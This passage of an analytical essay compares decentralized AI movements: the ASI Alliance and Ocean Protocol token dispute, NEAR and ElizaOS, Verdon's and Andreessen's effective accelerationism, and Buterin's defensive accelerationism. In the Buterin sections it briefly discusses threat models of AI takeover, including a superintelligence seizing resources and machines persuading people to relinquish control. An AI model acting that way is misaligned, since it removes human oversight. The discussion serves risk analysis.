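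Most of the FET then went on sale. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping 120 million in Fetch.ai tokens*, citing the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps, reported that nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm by October 14. Ocean put the money raised at about $22.4 million. A sale that large would push the price down, but that alone does not obviously explain the gap between the two figures.

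In a post of October 24 collected by Bubblemaps (2025), the news site Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return the tokens to settle the dispute. Any such deal evidently fell through, because Fetch and three token holders sued in federal court in Manhattan on November 4. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, they accuse Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO, Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon of fraud and breach of contract, among other things. They allege that Ocean called OceanDAO "fully decentralized and autonomous" while a small group could move its assets without a vote, and that the sales, equal to more than 10% of the FET in circulation, drove down the price.

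Ocean denies this, and its lawyer called the case "a very strange lawsuit". According to BeInCrypto's *Ocean Protocol denies token theft allegations*, the foundation argues that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so neither owes the Alliance anything. It says Fetch is in breach for failing to put 110.9 million FET into the contract that converts OCEAN. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) records that the defendants challenged the New York court's jurisdiction in February 2026, partly because the founders live in Germany and Romania.

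Ocean often points out that it gave up control of the OCEAN token contract in 2023. That stopped it from creating more tokens or changing the rules, but the keyholders could still spend the tokens already in the community wallet. Even if Ocean wins on every legal point, its defense relies on OceanDAO being separate from the foundation, which would not make OceanDAO answerable to token holders.

The ASI Alliance raised this problem itself in *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, asking who had chosen the keyholders, what OceanDAO had voted on since its grants program, and whether any vote had authorized the conversion and sales. These are good questions, but the Alliance asked them late. Before the split, it had said on its own website that the global community governed Ocean through OceanDAO, with token holders voting on funding and the roadmap.

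### The Alliance in late 2026

Fetch and SingularityNET remain, along with CUDOS, a computing-power project that token holders voted to admit in 2024. Their main joint technical project is ASI Chain, a blockchain for AI. On SingularityNET's existing network, AI programs run outside the blockchain, which only helps them find and pay each other. Goertzel wants parts of the AI's reasoning to run on ASI Chain itself, using MeTTa, the programming language of his Hyperon system. In November 2025, in the Web3 CMO Stories episode *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI at SingularityNET*, he announced a version for developers and promised a full test network early in 2026. Forkast reported in 2026 that the chain was still at the developer stage.

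In September 2026 a thief broke into the Alliance's bridges, the programs that move tokens between blockchains. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reported that the thief took 8.7 million FET from Fetch's bridge and created 400 million tokens of NuNet, a SingularityNET spinoff. Hours later the thief used SingularityNET's bridge to create 900 million AGIX and a billion tokens of two other projects. The thief made about $2.25 million. FET fell only 5%, since the stolen FET tokens were genuine, but the prices of the counterfeited tokens collapsed. The blockchain analysts Bitquery warned that most of the signing keys had still not changed.

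The episode bears on the claim that tokens are a secure form of ownership, because anyone who held AGIX as a share in the network found that a person with the right keys could issue hundreds of millions more tokens. It does not discredit tokens in general, since thieves rob ordinary companies too.

### NEAR and the Eliza agents

NEAR, a blockchain project founded by Illia Polosukhin and Alexander Skidanov, calls its version of the idea "user-owned AI". Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He objects to the large labs because he thinks a company under pressure to increase revenue will shape its assistant to suit itself while collecting its users' private conversations. NEAR therefore runs models inside sealed areas of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read them.

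"Owned" here mainly means that users control their data and can trust the assistant to work for them. But Polosukhin has also proposed financial ownership. In November 2024 he described a plan for an open model with 1.4 trillion parameters, which would cost about $160 million. NEAR would sell tokens to pay for it, and holders would earn fees from its use. Holders would therefore want high fees and heavy use, which conflicts with users' interest in low fees and an assistant that doesn't try to keep them talking. The plan works as user ownership only if the holders and users are largely the same people.

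In October 2024 the programmer Shaw Walters launched ai16z, an investment fund organized as a DAO and jokingly named after the venture capital firm a16z. An AI agent modeled on the investor Marc Andreessen was to choose the investments, with advice from token holders. The project's more lasting product was Eliza, free software for building agents that can post on social media and trade tokens. Many people used it to launch agents with their own tokens. Walters renamed the project ElizaOS in January 2025. That August his company, Eliza Labs, sued Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, alleging that X had extracted technical information from Eliza Labs, suspended its account and then released competing agents.

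Walters thus objects more to the platforms that agents depend on than to anyone's plan for superintelligence. Eliza is open because of its software license, and anyone can copy it without a token. An Eliza agent can also run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case the agent's token holders still depend on that lab. Goertzel has made a similar complaint about his competitors, telling Web3 CMO Stories that most AI-blockchain projects slightly adapt an open model from a big technology company and let people pay for it in tokens. He saw nothing wrong with that, but did not think it would get anyone beyond big tech's own approach.

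### From everyone's benefit to the holder's share

The older argument was about what an AGI would do to people who had no part in building it. Token projects also promise votes and a share of the rewards to a smaller group, the people who contribute or buy tokens. Someone who doesn't contribute and can't afford tokens gets neither, however much the AGI affects their life.

Token buyers have become a large part of the audience for this case. The merger announcement, published in ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, criticized AI systems "whose inner workings are hidden from the public" and listed faster investment in AGI among the benefits. When Ocean left, its notice opened by saying that exchanges could list OCEAN separately again. Ocean also planned to buy back tokens and destroy them to raise their value. Goertzel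 complained to Web3 CMO Stories that the crypto world is "largely full of people trying to make short-term profits", and that this makes it hard to persuade anyone else that blockchains could lead to a beneficial AGI.

Defenders of tokens can answer that even idealistic projects need money for computers. Even OpenAI added its for-profit arm largely because it needed more capital than donors would give. A venture investor usually wants a seat on the board and a sale or stock listing within about a decade. McConaghy told Rutt that tokens give a project a treasury and enough time to work on hard problems. The best example is SingularityNET, which has paid for years of work on Hyperon, an approach that most of the industry ignores, and no investor has been able to make Goertzel switch to language models.

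Money raised through tokens still comes with conditions. A foundation that pays its staff out of its own tokens needs people to keep buying them, so it has to keep up public excitement, and its budget shrinks when the market falls. The lack of a controlling investor also doesn't put token holders in charge. SingularityNET's early buyers had little power to stop Goertzel if they decided his unfashionable idea was bad.

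## The effective accelerationist case against central control

Effective accelerationists are content for ordinary companies to build AI, without a token or a new kind of owner, as long as many companies compete and nobody supervises the competition. The movement's founders argued from physics that civilization should grow as fast as it can, and from the study of evolution that central control slows growth. Much of their argument about control does not depend on the physics.

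### A joke name and a serious complaint

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, was working on quantum computing at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, when he opened an anonymous Twitter account during the pandemic. He chose the name Beff Jezos so that anyone trying to identify him would look at Amazon. In July 2026 he told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu, that restrictions on what he could say in public had started to limit his thinking.

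Verdon found people to talk to in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio chat rooms. In March 2023 he and a co-founder of the movement, known only as bayeslord, told the story to Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, and Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit. A hand-typed transcript appears on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. bayeslord recalled talking with five or ten people, sometimes twenty, at three or four in the morning. They mocked effective altruists and AI safety advocates, whom Verdon compared to hall monitors, and one of the group, called Zesty, came up with "effective accelerationism" as a parody of the altruists' name. Verdon also described the movement as a revolt by talented engineers whom big technology companies were crushing with bureaucracy.

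He announced it in a tweet in May 2022. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several people asked what it was. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its members "absolutely bonkers".

The founders wrote little on purpose. According to bayeslord, they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they published some principles and found that this gave critics less to attack. Verdon told Manifold that he had also exaggerated deliberately, because social media reward opposite extremes. He took the position farthest from AI safety and played it as a character, posting up to a hundred times a day. His long interviews are therefore a better guide to his beliefs than his tweets.

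Verdon and Andreessen wanted acceleration for somewhat different reasons. Verdon thought that pessimism about technology was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022, and that it helps bring about the bad future it predicts. He wanted an equally contagious optimism, as he explained in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Andreessen's reason was economic. He thought the main trouble since the 1970s had been too little change, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He asked Verdon whether this view was e/acc, and Verdon agreed that it was.

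### From heat to markets

Writing as beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon set out the theory in July 2022. He had worked it out with bayeslord, and it goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
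2. Living things are especially good at it. They seek out free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and by copying themselves they use up more of it. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence lets an organism find resources much faster than it could by waiting for its genes to change.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made up of many people. In a capitalist economy they compete, and resources go to the ones that are useful to civilization. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, which adapts without anyone planning it.
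5. People should help this process to go faster and should not try to hold it back.

The British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a form of intelligence in the 1990s. Andreessen pointed out in the March 2023 conversation that Land's version was darker, because it treated capitalism as a machine with its own goals and humanity as its slave. Masad answered that for e/acc it is a thing that "keeps giving". The movement adopted Land's description of capitalism but saw it as good for humanity.

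The physics behind the first step is real. A result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem compares the probability that a tiny system follows some path with the probability that it follows the same path backwards:

P(path) / P(reverse path) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature of those surroundings and k is a constant. The more heat a change releases, the less likely it is to reverse. England used this to suggest that matter with energy flowing through it can drift into states that it reaches by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy, because it cannot easily leave them.

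Verdon went further and wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The theorem does not support this, because it compares a change with its own reversal and does not rank all possible futures by the heat they would release. How likely a future is also depends on how easily matter can reach it. By the fourth step the argument has become an analogy, because an equation about heat does not describe how a company makes money.

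### Where the physics turns into advice

The first four steps in the notes describe what tends to happen. The fifth is advice, which Verdon supports by saying that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". But as the philosopher David Hume observed in the 18th century, facts about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be done. Even if the universe did favor growth, people would need a further reason to help it along. A commenter on beff's post made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

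Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon on this for much of a three-hour debate, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). He asked, for example, whether someone who wants to maximize free energy should want a false vacuum to collapse. Some physicists think empty space may be in this unstable state, and that its collapse would release energy and destroy everything we know. Anyone who doesn't want that must value something besides free energy, and Verdon conceded at one point that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values.

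He gave his best defense later, to Manifold. Many effective altruists want to increase pleasure and reduce suffering. Verdon regards both as signals that evolution produced, rough estimates of whether a creature is likely to survive and pass on its genes. People who chase the signal for its own sake end up with slot machines and drugs, so he would rather measure survival itself and the energy it requires. His yardstick is the Kardashev scale, which grades civilizations by the power they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version the grade is

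K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a grade of about 0.73, and using ten times as much would add 0.1.

The scale is objective in that anyone can check the figure, but that doesn't make a higher figure the right goal. An empire that works its people to exhaustion ranks the same as a free society that uses as much energy. The scale therefore gives a reason to oppose central control only if central control slows growth, and Verdon needs a separate argument to show that it does.

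He also makes a more practical appeal, "accelerate or die". People and countries that adopt new technology will outcompete those that don't, so anyone who wants their descendants or ideas to last should adopt it too. This avoids Hume's problem because it starts from something people already want. But many people want humans in particular to last, and Verdon is at peace with a future that includes machines with no tie to humanity. In the notes he compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. This is a bad comparison because that belief was a mistake about astronomy, while a parent who wants human grandchildren isn't mistaken about any fact.

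### Why speed needs variety

The argument about control starts from a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a simple version, several types compete. Type i has a share pᵢ of the total and grows at a rate fᵢ, and the average growth rate is f̄ = Σ pᵢfᵢ. A type's share rises if it grows faster than the average:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

If each type's own rate stays fixed, the average changes only because the shares do:

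df̄/dt = Σ fᵢpᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Var(f)

Var(f) is the variance, a measure of how widely the growth rates differ. Suppose two companies split a market equally, and one grows by 20% a year while the other doesn't grow. The average growth rate is 10% and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises at first by about one percentage point a year as the faster company gains market share. If both companies grew by 10%, the average would stay the same.

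In the March 2023 conversation, Verdon argued from this that a society must tolerate variety, including some bad outcomes, to adapt quickly. Regulators, in his view, want less variety because a uniform system is easier to predict and steer. He concluded that wanting to slow down and wanting control are "the same goal".

Verdon also thought that planners would steer badly even with good intentions. His reasons were much the same as those More took from Hayek in 1991, though Verdon may have reached them another way. He added that if someone corrupts the people at the top, the whole system goes wrong. His emphasis on variety adds a newer argument, that planners also destroy the experiments that would produce the knowledge they lack.

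His example was the pandemic. China imposed one policy on the whole country, while American states tried different ones and, he said, found a good balance between caution and economic growth much sooner. The example better supports having many governments than having none, since each state still regulated its residents.

If control reduces variety and speed requires variety, as Verdon argues, then control slows things down. That doesn't show that people who want to slow down want control, since they may simply think the technology is dangerous. Control also doesn't slow everything. The US Army directed the secret program that built the atomic bomb in a few years. Central direction can be very fast when the goal is clear, although it is probably worse at discovering which goals are worth pursuing.

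Verdon applied the idea to AI research, describing the search for better models as a kind of evolution in which millions of people experimenting would beat 200 researchers in San Francisco. bayeslord was more cautious, and expected power to become more centralized if models kept improving as companies spent more on computing. On the whole, models have kept improving this way, and a few companies with enormous data centers now train the most capable ones.

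### The panopticon in Bostrom's paper

bayeslord traced some of the movement's fear of control to an academic paper that the two founders had discussed in January 2022. "Super paraphrasing", bayeslord described it as a recommendation for a global panopticon, a system that watches everyone, with predictive policing and a world government. The pandemic had made that seem more realistic, and so had the growing political influence of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX.

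Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have had the same idea, and someone would eventually have used such a bomb on a city.

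Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every dangerous act, no world body can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

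Bostrom argued that extremely effective surveillance could protect against lone attackers and that strong global governance could restrain states. He described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. But he left open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and declined to judge whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the harms. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Verdon shares this worry about a single point of failure.

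So bayeslord was wrong to call the panopticon a recommendation, but had some reason to be alarmed, because Bostrom counted the hypothesis as a reason to build up these powers. He thought a surveillance system might have to exist before anyone could see the danger it was meant to prevent, since a blogger might explain how to misuse a biology paper within days of its publication. He also noted that a single dominant superpower would be enough to solve this one problem.

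The paper is a serious challenge to the argument from variety. If n people can each cause a disaster, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, then the chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a million people has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Fisher's equation is about the average, but in Bostrom's example the most destructive person decides the outcome for everyone.

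bayeslord had an answer of sorts, though not one aimed at Bostrom. If a few companies keep powerful models on their own servers while everyone else's abilities stay low, then anyone who builds a malicious model can gain a great deal from it. If capabilities spread step by step, banks, hospitals and everyone else can adapt as they go. bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after the investors' term for an advantage over the market. It is a good answer for threats such as computer hacking, where defenders can use the same tools. It doesn't help with Szilard's imaginary bomb, because owning one does not protect anybody from a neighbor who has another.

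### Andreessen takes it to investors

In the March 2023 conversation, Andreessen compared AI safety advocates to a priestly class in San Francisco or Oxford who want to decide humanity's future for everyone else. He called this "the communist impulse". He cited Lenin, who spent years abroad writing articles that few people read until the German government sent him home on a train. He warned his listeners about scribblers backed by governments.

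That October, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website. He adopted Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" and endorsed accelerationism. He listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the enemy's ideas. He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Andreessen named the Beff Jezos account a "patron saint of techno-optimism". The same list included bayeslord, Hayek and Land.

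"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" made e/acc easier for investors and founders to accept, mostly because Andreessen left out the movement's strangest ideas. Its founders were prepared for intelligence to leave the human body behind, but Andreessen insisted that the "techno-capital machine" is pro-human and serves people. He relied less on thermodynamics than on familiar economics, citing William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. This suggests that customers get most of the benefit even when one company owns the technology.

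That is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI will make only its owners rich. It doesn't address the worry about power, because a company can pass nearly all the economic value to its customers and still decide what the technology will do. Andreessen's firm had also invested in AI and cryptocurrency companies that regulation might have held back, so the theory he was promoting suited his investments.

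### Verdon on who ends up in charge

By July 2026, Verdon was saying in an interview on Manifold that his side had won, at least for now, and that the American government's AI policy was broadly fair. He recorded the interview in Berkeley, at a conference venue popular with AI safety advocates, and was friendlier to them than he had been in his tweets. He thought most of them meant well but were trying to "kill variance" because they could not bear uncertainty.

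He warned mainly about the people who would come after them, because any concentration of power attracts self-interested people, whom he compared to parasites that fool the body's immune system. He said he believed Amodei was a good person, but that someone less honest could still take over Anthropic and everything it had built. A network with many centers can keep working after losing one, which makes it harder to capture than an organization with a single center.

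Hsu helped Verdon lay out the political version of the argument. Controlling AI would require authority over the whole world, because if one small country such as Singapore kept building AI while everyone else stopped, it would overtake them. That authority would decide who may build what, and whoever ran it could rule everyone else. Verdon imagined a world government using a single powerful AI to manufacture public consent, making democracy an illusion. He said he would rather die than let that happen.

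He cited a recent case in which, by his account, Anthropic's model was used in warfare against the company's wishes, and the company could then no longer offer the model to its other customers. He argued that the dispute would not have mattered if OpenAI and xAI had had equally strong models. The case shows that a well-meaning lab can lose control of what it builds. But Anthropic had got ahead by competing in a market with few rules, which weakens the case as evidence that free competition keeps power spread out.

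Verdon considers a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger because he thinks whoever is far ahead can predict and dominate everyone else. He wants people to contribute to open-source AI or join smaller labs, and he wants everyone to own a personal AI. He also wants a legal right to computing power, modeled on the American right to bear arms. These positions support a balance of AI capabilities more than faster development. If AI helps build better AI, a faster race could widen the gap he fears. He and Buterin discussed that question in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

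### Keeping the good surprises

Hsu objected that safety advocates might welcome as much variety as possible, provided that the chance of something going terribly wrong for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can have that much variety with so little risk, because breakthroughs come from the same extreme and unpredictable events as disasters. He argued that a society that suppresses these events becomes rigid and fails when the world changes around it.

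Regulators do often find it hard to tell a future breakthrough from a future disaster. But societies make this kind of trade all the time. Verdon praised San Francisco's startup investors, who back many odd ideas and earn huge returns from a few. They can afford to do so partly because the law limits their losses to the money they invested, which encourages people to experiment.

Leahy's debate with Verdon on Machine Learning Street Talk covered harder cases, including leaded gasoline and whether society should ban any technology at all. Leaded gasoline sold well for decades while it poisoned people who had never bought it. Fisher's "fitness" is only a rate of growth, and a product's sales can grow quickly because its makers don't pay for the damage it does. After governments banned leaded gasoline, levels of lead in people's blood fell, although much of the harm to those already exposed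 was permanent.

A mistake that caused extinction would leave nobody to correct it. A policy that each decade had a 90% chance of tripling the world's wealth and a 10% chance of ending civilization would multiply expected wealth by 2.7 every decade, but civilization would have only about a 35% chance of surviving a century. Verdon told Manifold that he wants civilization to last as long as possible, and by that standard the policy is a bad one, however much wealth it might create.

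He replies that standing still is also risky, because a civilization that had given up on advanced technology might be unable to deflect an asteroid. He also rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because AI can strengthen defenses as well as attack them. He said that present systems have little or no drive to preserve themselves, though he allowed that this might change. He compared caution to keeping one's savings out of the stock market, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But an investor's wealth compounds only if no single loss wipes it out. The risk of an asteroid does not justify much haste either, since a strike large enough to end civilization is very unlikely in any one century. The dispute therefore depends on how likely AI is to cause an irreversible disaster and whether going slower would make one less likely, and the theory of variety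 does not answer either question.

### When somebody wins the competition

Competition can also destroy the variety that e/acc values. In the example of the two companies, the one that grows by 20% a year ends up with nearly the whole market. The variance in growth rates falls toward zero, and the average stops rising. Fisher's process therefore continues only if new companies keep entering the market, and in AI they need a great deal of money to start.

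Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. In 2023, Verdon explained how that might work for AI, using Netflix as an analogy. He expected OpenAI to attract users with prices below its costs, then raise prices or let quality slip, and users to respond by switching to models they ran themselves. That is plausible for everyday uses, where a smaller model is often good enough. For the most advanced work, users can leave only if someone else has paid to train a comparable model.

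He admitted in the same conversation that companies with supercomputers had the advantage "for now", and said that people like him had a duty to spread ownership of computing power. bayeslord thought that chips were the most fragile point in the plan, because few factories can make them and a government could easily restrict their sale. Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing a different kind of chip that it hopes will use far less energy. He predicted to Manifold that such hardware would drive the next boom, but acknowledged that he was biased. Cheap, efficient chips might well spread power more widely, but large companies could buy more of them.

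In the same interview, Verdon said that he used to want no centralization at all but now thinks a balance is important. He argued that because only a little information can reach the top of a society, only a few simple instructions should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. A simple limit on how much of the world's computing power one company may own would seem to fit that principle and would also protect variety, but Verdon did not propose one. He thought that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense, but that it was best to have none until people understood how the technology works.

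## The defensive accelerationist case

Buterin shares Verdon's fear of whoever might end up controlling AI, but he also thinks AI could kill everyone. He set out his position in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a 10,000-word essay published in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to the manifesto. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. He pointed out that the world wars and the 1918 influenza appear as dips in a chart of life expectancy, but the gains from a century of better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger.

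Buterin argued that Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" did not produce these improvements by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research that governments and companies funded because they were worried about climate change. People therefore have some choice about which technologies come first, and Buterin wants them to choose those that offer protection without putting anyone in charge. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Effective altruists already had a similar idea, "differential technology development", and he described d/acc as a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

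### Three ways AI could go wrong

Buterin puts AI in a different class from the telephone and the airplane because it is "a new type of mind" that may overtake ours. People have feared most new technologies, and he grants that the pessimists were wrong on balance. But he thinks the closest precedent for AI is the rise of humans above other animals, which harmed many of those animals.

Buterin's first worry, like Yudkowsky's, was extinction, because a superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to take the Earth's resources and treat people as a threat. Nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that would still work in situations its designers never imagined. Buterin admitted that this argument is speculative, but thought it deserved attention because it had survived more than a decade of criticism.

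He also doubts that people would keep any real say in a world they shared with a friendly superintelligence. When he asked for a fictional future with superintelligence that people would want to live in, most respondents named Iain Banks's Culture novels. In them, machines called Minds treat humans kindly but make every important decision, so Buterin considers the humans pets. Star Trek's crews give orders to their computers, but he thinks this could not last, because rivals who let the machines decide would win. The machines might also persuade people to give up control of them. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

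The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen responded to the essay two days later in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He called this plausible but pointed out that computers have long been better than people at chess, a very competitive game, and show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example is less comforting than it looks because the organizers bar computers from the championship, and nobody can enforce a rule like that in business or war.

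Buterin's third worry is dictatorship. Even the most powerful emperors could not watch everyone, and they needed other people to carry out their orders. AI could remove both limits. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin feared that a ruling group of the same size could manage a whole country with similar tools. Robots would also obey orders to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

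### Against a free race and against a trusted few

Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc, especially when its members complain that regulators hold up new drugs, but their enthusiasm for military technology bothered him. He asked whether that enthusiasm required them to believe that America would always be the strongest country and always deserve to be.

Buterin also objected to the main alternative, favored by some people who worry about AI, of giving a multinational consortium a monopoly on the most advanced systems. He thought such a body could easily turn into a world government. He had also just seen a small trusted group fail at OpenAI. Ten days before he published, the company's nonprofit board, which was meant to put safety ahead of profit and check the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman without a proper explanation. The dismissal united employees behind Altman, and the board gave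 way when most of the staff threatened to quit.

Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen objected that Buterin's followers tend to want an alternative to government money, so they would naturally vote against a central authority. The polls are therefore weak evidence about the general public, but they suggest that many people who distrust central control would accept a slowdown if it applied to everybody, which is the opposite of what effective accelerationists would predict.

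Goertzel and Verdon hope that many competing AIs will keep each other in check. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and doubts that it would be stable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Ethereum's nodes can run any of several programs, so that a bug in one won't stop the whole network, but more than 70% of them once ran one program, Prysm. Prysm's share fell below 45% only because people in the community worked to get others to switch.

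In March 2024 he explained why AI might be harder to balance in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. If every AI improves by the same percentage each year, the leader's advantage stays in proportion. It grows if more capable systems also improve faster. In a simple model of this, an AI's ability x grows in proportion to its own square:

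dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

If one AI starts at a capability of 1 and its rival at 1.1, the rival will have reached 110 by the time the first reaches 10, so a 10% lead will have become an elevenfold one. Real research may not follow this curve, since each discovery could be harder to make than the last. But anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research, as Goertzel does, needs a reason to think the competitors will stay level.

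### How a technology can favor defense

Buterin says that a technology favors defense when it makes protecting people easier relative to attacking them. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this is part of the reason it can leave so much power to its cantons and to referendums. On the open grassland of Eurasia, by contrast, armies on horseback could strike from any direction, so people had to conquer or be conquered. But mountains have also sheltered many warlords, so easy defense seems to make free government possible without guaranteeing it.

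Buterin's main complaint about other advocates of decentralized AI is that spreading power without making defense easier creates demand for a new ruler. He argues that where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them, and that the protector may never give up power.

A small experiment had also taught Buterin that decentralized groups are bad at punishing people. Gitcoin, a grants program for Ethereum projects, divides a pool of money according to how many people donate to each project. In one round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter personalities whom many members thought undeserving. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that communities can agree on what to support much more easily than on whom to hurt, and that they often leave punishment to a central board. A community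 that can make attacks fail has less need for such a board. Faster vaccines, for instance, leave less reason to pursue people who break quarantine.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and informational kinds, and he has a long list of examples for each.

His physical examples concern survival more than weapons. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of food and other supplies, so he wants towns to be able to cope for a while when supplies fail. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, kept much of Ukraine online after Russia invaded. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like the same for electricity, with solar power in every home and village.

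For biological defense, Buterin wants air filters or ultraviolet lamps in ordinary rooms. He imagined an engineered plague in which each patient infects 18 others, and guessed that cleaner indoor air might cut this to nine or fewer. An epidemic shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one new case on average, so at nine, masks, vaccines and staying at home would still have to prevent more than eight of every nine remaining infections. But filters and lamps work without anyone having to obey an order, and Buterin thinks the compulsory measures of the Covid pandemic caused a political backlash that could last for decades.

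The cyber category covers attacks that any reasonable person would recognize, such as breaking into someone's computer. One of his favorite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. For example, if a passport carries the issuing government's digital signature, its owner's phone could prove to a website that the signature is valid and comes from Canada without sending the owner's name. The phone can also generate a code that stays the same for each person, so a website can stop people from voting twice without being able to trace the code to them. The government still decides who gets a passport, so the technique does more to protect privacy than to spread power.

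With scams and misinformation, people often disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin calls protection against these informational defense, and his best example is Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to posts. Other users rate each note, and the system tries to separate its quality from its politics. It fits roughly this model to all the ratings:

rating ≈ friendliness of the user + helpfulness of the note + (polarity of the user × polarity of the note)

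Users who share a partisan note's polarity rate it high, and users on the other side rate it low. The last term accounts for both. X then shows the notes with the highest helpfulness, which people tend to like whatever their politics. One of the best notes Buterin reviewed corrected a claim that Covid was killing over 1,000 people a day, when that was the monthly figure. But the method is slow, and early in the war in Gaza some notes appeared a day after the false posts, when most readers had already made up their minds.

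Elon Musk controls both SpaceX and X, so two of these four technologies protect people only as long as he keeps providing them. Buterin has been more careful with the projects he funds himself, which must be open source.

### Staying close to the machine

Buterin acknowledged that none of this settles what to do about superintelligence. He suggests building AI that enhances human thinking rather than replacing it. He would start with tools in which a person and an AI take turns, such as image editors that let an artist correct each draft. Brain-computer interfaces could later shorten the exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually upload their minds to computers. If people have to respond at every step, the AI also has fewer chances to make plans that nobody wanted.

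Wiblin was not persuaded, because he expected competition to eliminate the human part of a human-machine mind. He said that nobody would build an aircraft around a bird to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, since the bird would only slow it down. Buterin replied that flight is an easy task to specify, whereas much of intelligence consists of dealing with other people, which evolution has made us good at. He added that developers already build AI around humans, since they train it on text and video that humans made. This is a good reason to expect people to be useful for a while, but it does not explain why they would stay useful once machines had learned what they could from them. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually push people out.

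### The odds, and whom people trust

In 2023 Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10%. By March 2024 he had lowered it to 8% or 9%, because he thought models had improved less over the previous year than many people expected and companies were taking the risks more seriously. The first reason is weaker now, given GPT-6 Astra's results.

Wiblin, whose own estimate was around 10%, called this a maximally inconvenient figure. People who put the chance at one in a thousand will want to go faster for the benefits, and people who put it at one in two will want to stop, but at 10% there is a serious argument for either. Buterin compared it to Covid, which was too dangerous to ignore but not dangerous enough for everyone to agree on what to do.

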